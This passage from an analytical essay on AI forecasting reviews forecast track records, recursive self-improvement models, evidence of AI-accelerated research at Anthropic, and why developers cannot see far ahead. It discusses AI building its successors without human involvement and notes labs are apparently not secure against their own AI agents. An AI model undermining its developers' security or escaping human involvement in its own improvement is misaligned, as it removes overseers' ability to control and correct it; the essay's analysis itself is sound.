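The medians also don't show how little the panel agreed. Across the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's best-known figure, the 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, is partly a forecast of other people's opinions, because the question asked which of three scenarios the average panellist would say, in 2030, best matched the world. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after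 a critic found an error in how it had presented this question.

### A problem expected to last until 2054

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The December 2024 survey went to people who had published at top conferences, and more than 1,000 replied. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

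AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Researchers surveyed 21 months earlier had predicted such a result about 28 years too late. Their forecast had not improved since the 2023 survey. VentureBeat reported that they had then put such a result 27 years off, at about 2050.

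LEAP's experts did only slightly better. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

The researchers' median date doesn't show how much probability they gave to the next two years, so how badly their forecast failed is hard to judge. They were unlucky or somewhat overconfident if they gave it 10%, as LEAP did, but they had misunderstood the field if they gave it one in a thousand. The date was also imprecise. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in the same survey series for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart, and that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

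### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype. He concluded that he had been too cautious.

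As a LEAP panellist, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but he says the actual score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He gave a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

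Todd's other forecasts held up better. He predicted an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had already reached $100 billion in July. His own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high.

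In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This ranking fits the benchmark results but may not last. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is also slightly too strong. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey had predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, answering in August 2025, predicted a lower score for a year later. The surveys may have counted scores differently, but the comparison suggests that the forecasts depended at least as much on who was asked as on what the forecasters knew.

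Todd found two mistakes in his own method. One was that he often picked a number halfway between two trends, because in early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Picking the midpoint was reasonable when both possibilities seemed about equally likely, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

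He also wrongly assumed that benchmark scores rise by a steady number of points. On an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmarks, steady progress multiplies the *odds*, the ratio of problems solved to problems failed, by a constant factor. Progress that roughly doubles the odds takes a score from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. Someone who sees a two-point rise at the bottom of the curve and expects another two points will guess far too low.

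Even with the right curve, a forecast can be far off. Suppose a forecaster had used it at the end of 2025 to predict the next year's FrontierMath score, assuming the odds would grow by the same factor as in the past year. Measured from the 2% that stood before o3, the odds had grown 34-fold, which would give a forecast of 96%. Measured from o3's 24%, they had little more than doubled, which would give 60%. The forecasts differ only because one baseline comes from just before o3 and the other from just after.

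### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might learn to automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. Todd points out that this was the single course of events its authors considered most likely, and that their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030. Readers still often treat the scenario as a prediction that these events would happen on schedule.

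The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the numbers in the AI 2027 scenario with what happened and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months.

The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, which happened in October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was on schedule against the corrected version. The average also depends on the method used. The median of the 15 individual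 predictions is 84%, but seven of them were about compute, so the authors averaged within categories first.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may come from removing older predictions from the calculation, including the one about SWE-bench Verified, but the faster trends in time horizons and revenue also support a higher estimate. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

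Several of the scenario's other predictions failed. It has China merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. It also has the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The authors now think the lead was no more than two months at the end of 2025, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meets that security standard, because they are not secure against their own AI agents.

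A score of 70% to 90% is very good for a scenario that many people called fantasy. But *AI 2027*'s own grading mostly covers its predictions that existing trends would continue. The scenario became famous for its claim about how quickly AI would improve once it could do the research itself, which events so far have not tested.

### Jobs, growth and forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have not erred in the same direction. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

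One reason is that a single model release can raise a benchmark record in a day, even if nobody uses the model. Employment changes only after thousands of organisations buy the system, learn where they can trust it and reorganise their work around it. Revenue changes more slowly than benchmarks but faster than employment, because it rises as soon as the keenest customers start paying. It can also grow enormously without noticeably changing economic statistics, since $100 billion a year is about 0.1% of world output.

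These forecasts were also easier to get right. A forecast that national employment will look much as it did last year is usually correct, whether or not the forecaster understands AI, but it will fail badly in a year when employment changes sharply. A more demanding prediction, which can't be scored yet, comes from LEAP's experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expect white-collar employment to grow by only 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued.

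According to Todd, most LEAP panellists also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. They expected it to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. But the panel's organisers had given them a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper whose later version implies about 4.1%, so the panellists were predicting that use would double. If the figures are comparable, actual use rose by only about 40%. The panellists therefore overestimated growth, and their forecast was too low only because the baseline was too low.

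Forecasters have more clearly overestimated other things. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey expected job losses and safety fears to make technology a leading public concern in 2025, but it barely registered as one. An analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that participants had underestimated benchmark results but overestimated compute, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who had answered the AI Digest survey for 2025 reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use.

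### Tests over three and five years

Forecasters already know most of the answer when they predict one year ahead, so their accuracy at that range is little evidence of how well they can predict further ahead. The best test of longer-range probability forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

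The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
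| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply skeptical of new technology.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat that rule. People who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view about long-term risks, so a good record over three years did not help identify whose predictions for the century to believe.

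Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is a rare forecast that can be checked over five years. He wrote it as a year-by-year story in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked the story's claims and found that the technical ones mostly held up. Kokotajlo had described text predictors turning into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then into agents that work in groups. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, which Nardo counts as correct, and he called 2026 the age of the AI assistant.

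Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions were less accurate. He expected large amounts of effective AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political opinions, and an internet split into separate ideological zones, each with its own services. He has since said that he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion.

Nardo thinks Kokotajlo and others like him succeeded because they took steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. There is no comparable trend for predicting how a political party will come to see AI, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo argues that these questions will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the people with the best records are losing their advantage. *AI 2027* fits this pattern, since its technical forecasts are roughly on track but its forecast about China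 was wrong.

*What 2026 Looks Like* has two weaknesses as evidence that five-year forecasts can work. First, people still read it because it came true, and nobody has graded a representative sample of what others wrote in 2021 about the future of AI. Second, it was a story without probabilities. Kokotajlo got the order of events right, which is impressive, but a company planning its safeguards would also have needed to know how well the agents of 2026 could do particular tasks, and he made few testable predictions about that.

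### One surprise counted many times

The record contains many underestimates, but they are not all separate pieces of evidence, because one cause can produce several. For example, all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament depended on language models improving faster than expected. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the forecasts would be indefensible. But if faster improvement in language models was enough to produce all four, the chance could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, 2.3% (about one in 43), which would make the result poor but not extraordinary.

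The misses of 2025 and 2026 are similarly connected. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and Navier–Stokes all reward long reasoning in mathematics or code, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who doubted that it would stay fast made forecasts that were too low on all four. Because these misses are not independent, Todd's 18 months are closer to one observation than to a dozen.

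Forecasters also underestimated benchmark results in the 2022 tournament and the one before it, so the tendency is probably real. A forecaster has good reason to start from the recent trend and to distrust the feeling that a test is too hard for AI. It is much less clear how far to go beyond the trend, and the people who follow AI most closely have changed their minds in both directions. During 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research lowered their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. Several models then exceeded the same researcher's expectations. The *AI 2027* team also moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.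 The main reason was three to five months of faster progress in coding.

A forecast that is bad over 18 months can also turn out to be good over five years. Suppose somebody predicts that time horizons will double every seven months, but they double every four months for the first two years. The forecast will then be too low by a factor of about six. If growth slows to one doubling every 14 months after that, perhaps because compute becomes scarce, the forecast will be exactly right at the end of the fifth year.

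Only two full, non-overlapping five-year periods have passed since the current era of neural networks began in 2012, so there have been few independent tests of five-year forecasts. Yearly forecasts can be tested more often. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These predictions cover eight separate years, so no single surprise can explain all the results, but each looked only 12 months ahead. The first large set of five-year forecasts with probabilities attached to come due will be LEAP's predictions for 2030, and results on FrontierMath have already passed the median forecast.

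## What happens to the forecasts if AI does the research?

Most of the trends that forecasters extend come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now write much of the research code and run some of the experiments. *Automated AI research* means that AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help. Each better model could then speed up work on the next, which would change the growth rates behind a five-year forecast.

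### The feedback loop

Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Improvements tend to get harder to find because researchers make the easy ones first.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research work as the last. A team working at a constant speed would need 18 months for the next doubling. But more efficient AI helps the team work faster. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the team's speed rises by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 2 every time efficiency doubles.

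| Doubling | Speed rises 1.2 times | Speed rises 1.5 times | Speed rises 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Third | 19 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Fourth | 23 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Fifth | 29 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Total | 98 months | 60 months | 37 months |

Progress slows if the difficulty of the research rises faster than the team's speed, stays steady if they rise equally, and accelerates if speed rises faster. These cases are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling is complete after 27 months if progress slows, 24 if it stays steady and 21 if it accelerates, and ordinary measurement error could hide a difference of that size. The fifth doubling comes five years earlier in the fastest case than in the slowest.

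If the right-hand column continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They note that in finite systems, friction usually bends the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by the researcher Thomas Kwa, expresses the same idea as a formula (R&D is research and development):

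growth rate of S = R / S^β

S is algorithmic efficiency, R is the rate at which the company produces research, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder. Kwa lets β range from 0.3 to 1, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next one between 1.2 and 2 times as hard.

R depends on compute, the number of human researchers and the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest and get through 1/(1 − f) times as much work. That is twice as much when AI does half the tasks, 10 times as much at 90% and 100 times as much at 99%, so automating the last few tasks increases output far more than automating the first few.

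Companies have so far offset the rising difficulty by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. If they can't keep expanding as quickly, help from AI might only replace the lost growth. IFP, an American think tank, thinks even fully automated research might only continue the present trend.

### Chips for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. If a company has enough chips for 100 test runs a week, a million AI researchers could propose many more ideas but still test only 100 of them. They could make better use of those runs by choosing more promising ideas, writing faster code and learning more from small models. But results from small models can be misleading, since some improvements, such as the Transformer, show their full value only in large training runs. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer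 chips for experiments.

In computing, *Amdahl's law* is the rule that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If experiments take 40% of a research project's time and AI cuts the time for everything else to zero, the project finishes only 2.5 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested a less restrictive rule, which Kwa (2026) uses in a separate analysis:

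research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, researchers who work 10 times as fast produce 3.5 times as much research, and researchers who work 100 times as fast produce about 13 times as much. Research output has no ceiling, but each further gain in labour adds less. In METR's simple model, AI acts like extra researchers working in parallel, who are less useful than the same researchers working faster. In that model, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5.

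No company has ever had a vast supply of expert labour and a fixed number of chips, so nobody knows which of these rules is closest to the truth. But scarce compute does not necessarily prevent acceleration. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, and that research productivity rises tenfold while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. He sets the length of this transition at 18 months. The first half of the advance then takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These values are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a feedback loop can stay slow for more than a year and then speed up abruptly.

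### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated the gain for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. Taking the eightfold figure at face value, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much research. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person to do the same job, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the researcher's gain falls to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Under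 Greenblatt's rule, even a gain of 2.8 makes research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same.

Greenblatt's own estimate was much lower. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI tools made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast at the start of April 2026. He thought they made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from sources such as larger training runs. He wrote this just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so his estimates don't account for that model.

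Staff give much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, users of the best internal model estimated that they produced around 12 times as much.

Greenblatt thinks such answers are inflated because people are usually asked how long their current work would take without AI. That work now includes low-value jobs they took on because AI does them well, such as building a display that nobody would have bothered to code by hand. He would instead ask how much faster people would have to work without AI to be just as well off.

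Surveys are also unreliable for simpler reasons. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were using older tools, and many had little experience with them, so Anthropic's staff may not misjudge the effect by as much. Still, the developers' error is a good reason not to treat the 12 as a measurement.

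Anthropic also tested how well Claude does research. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, AI agents researched how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

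Claude's judgement about what to try next is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, then asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

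Anthropic published its account a week after filing confidentially to go public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype. That is a reason to give more weight to tests that outsiders can repeat and to evidence from people who don't work at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's trend and Epoch AI's

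If AI is speeding up research, its capabilities should eventually improve faster. In 2026, Anthropic and Epoch AI got different answers when they looked for this effect in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic found a steeper trend beginning with its Mythos models. IFP notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent speed-up. Epoch AI says the record score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

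Both could be right, because Anthropic was tracking its own models and Epoch AI was tracking the best model from any company. Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's models rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Part of the faster rise was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points below the record when it came out and Fable 5 set a new one.

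Even the overall record doesn't clearly show that progress has sped up. It rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by about 18 a year from then until June 2026. But no model had beaten the June record by the start of August, and counting those extra weeks lowers the later rate to 15. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score also extends about three points either side, a quarter of the gain since October.

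Public scores leave out models that a company uses internally but has not released. METR saw Anthropic's scores for such models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Those scores contributed to the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 that METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that explanation out.

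*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Epoch AI's record scores give the same ratio, with rates of 18 and 13 points a year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If so, AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, based on the 1.9 figure, or 1.3, based on the 1.4 figure. According to Mowshowitz, 1.3 is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. By Greenblatt's rule, 1.7 would require researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's central guess and far below the factor of 12 that staff report.

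Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some internal disagreements.

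A trend can steepen for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, which people designed. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. The evidence so far suggests that progress at Anthropic really has accelerated and that AI is now the main cause. It is less clear whether the best models across the industry are improving faster, and the disagreement over a factor of 1.4 or 1.9 matters a great deal if AI keeps improving AI for five years.

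### When could AI take over the research?

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, set out his forecast in an essay, which The Decoder summarised in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed his with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They mainly discussed an *intelligence explosion*, in which the feedback loop becomes so fast that AI soon surpasses every human expert.

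| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | AI trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's simple model | AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks | Median date 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he meant a system that could make a better version of itself when asked. He argues that most AI research is routine engineering, such as enlarging a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that models are already good at this. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley objects that models may take over junior research work without acquiring the taste and creativity to plan a long research programme. Anthropic's test supports Bradley for now, since its models rarely improved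 on a researcher's good choices. But their results on poor choices improved noticeably in five months, and Clark's forecast allows more than two years.

METR's model gives a later date partly because Kwa chose cautious assumptions. AI never automates all of the research in his model, and people still limit how fast the rest gets done. He assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. The date depends most on how quickly improvements get harder and how readily better models can take over more tasks. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours on the work, so 2032 is best treated as one plausible result. Even so, in most of his simulations companies produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035.

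Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether the loop can run on better software alone. With a fixed stock of chips, the AIs doing the research would have to find enough improvements to keep getting better at finding more. In the extreme case, the loop could produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support more. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will automate the whole research process in 2027 at slightly above 50%, and he thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

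Kokotajlo has a good record of forecasting technical trends, but that record does not cover a loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he also gives a roughly one in five chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he divides AI progress and adoption into four stages. Models improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with them, and finally whole organisations and industries adapt. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

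His example is electricity in factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The large benefits came when they reorganised the factory around the assembly line, which they could do because electric power can go wherever a machine needs it. That took about 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

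Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and the company acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use.

Narayanan's argument is strongest for employment and economic growth, where forecasts of slow change have done well so far. It applies less well to capabilities that one person can use without reorganising anything. For example, within weeks of starting a security project with selected partners, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. AI may also help organisations adapt to it, which electricity couldn't do for factory owners, so 40 years could be too long. Narayanan applies his framework only until a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones.

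### Five years at a changing pace

The table shows how much progress the next five years would bring if the pace changed. One "year of progress" is what developers typically achieved in a year before AI helped much with research. The last column converts the progress into points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, at 0.55 points per year of progress. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about one point.

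| Pace over the next five years | Years of progress | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halves after two years | 3.5 | 1.9 points |
| Stays the same | 5 | 2.8 points |
| Doubles after one year, then stays there | 9 | 5 points |
| Doubles every year | 31 | 17 points |

The slowdown subtracts less than one point, while the single doubling adds more than two. A pace that doubles every year adds 14, which is far beyond what any existing benchmark could measure. Limits on chips, electricity or ideas would probably interrupt such a run, but even one lasting change of pace would make a forecast badly wrong. A sensible interval for 2031 therefore has to extend much further above the trend than below it. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth can accelerate itself like this, the median forecast may be little help in making decisions.

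Past data are little help in choosing between the rows. Kwa wanted to test METR's model against earlier years, but AI did hardly any AI research before 2025, so there was almost nothing to test it on. Forecasts therefore depend on how people model the loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the AI Futures Project improved its model after publishing *AI 2027*. The median date for fully automated coding moved by three to five years, more because the team changed how it modelled automated research than because of new evidence about AI. Kwa found that changing one assumption in that model, about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

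A steady trend would not settle the question either. If growth in compute slows while AI makes researchers more productive, the two changes could cancel out and benchmark scores would keep rising in a straight line. A forecaster would need separate data on compute, staff and automation to notice that the causes of the trend had changed, and companies keep much of that data confidential.

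## Why can the developers themselves not see further?

AI companies have confidential data that outside forecasters lack, but it mostly lets them see only months further ahead. A developer can test a model before outsiders know it exists, predict some features of the next one from small experiments, and plan the computing power for later ones. But the models of 2031 will depend on several rounds of research that nobody has done yet.

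### What developers know first

The best private evidence developers have is an unreleased model, because staff can try it, but this gives them only a short head start. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

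Rivals are often close behind. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day Mythos was announced that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. According to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at a conference a few days later that Mythos was "not a special model". He expected other companies to have equivalents within a few months.

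Small experiments can tell a developer something about a model it has not trained yet. OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers trained a series of small models with GPT-4's methods, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

L = a × C^b + c

C is the training compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, the researchers extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and predicted its loss very accurately.

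They also predicted some of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Results on single problems were too erratic to predict individually, with larger models sometimes doing worse than smaller ones, so the researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They then predicted an average for each group from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Most of these predictions were good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

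The method failed for other abilities. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at this, so a forecaster following the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

A 10,000-fold increase in compute takes almost six years at a growth rate of five times a year, so experiments like OpenAI's could support predictions past 2031, but only if developers keep using the same methods. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that the loss curve did not cover.

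Meta published a similar exercise in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It predicted its largest model's score on a set of school science questions across a 10,000-fold range of compute, and the prediction was slightly too low. Again, the test already existed and Meta had already chosen the model's design.

Companies can plan computing power further ahead, perhaps two or three years, because they know which data centres they have ordered. But these plans show only how large a future model could be, and even that can change. OpenAI, for example, probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

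### How far Mythos surprised Anthropic

According to *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, written by an audience member, Clark admitted in the lecture on 20 May 2026 that even the big AI companies are repeatedly surprised by how steep the jumps in capability are. The writer adds that Mythos's abilities were "a genuine shock at Anthropic", which is a paraphrase, not a quotation from Clark. In a comment under the notes, however, someone, presumably Clark, thanks the writer for an accurate account of "my talk".

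Anthropic has confirmed the jump in capabilities, but only partly confirmed that it came as a shock. In the system card, the company calls the jump a "striking leap", larger than those of most earlier releases. According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different."

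But Anthropic had some warning. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Clark also said at the April conference, as Washington Technology reports, that earlier models could find security flaws when researchers drew the ability out of them, so Anthropic expected its next really big model to have it built in.

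Anthropic seems to have foreseen the kind of ability Mythos would have but underestimated its strength. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that the dangerous skills came from general improvements, not special training in hacking. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned in testing by Mythos's ability to find flaws, turn them into usable pieces of an attack, and combine the pieces into a complete one. A complete attack requires every step to succeed, just as a long answer requires every digit to be right, so moderate gains at each step can produce a large gain in complete attacks.

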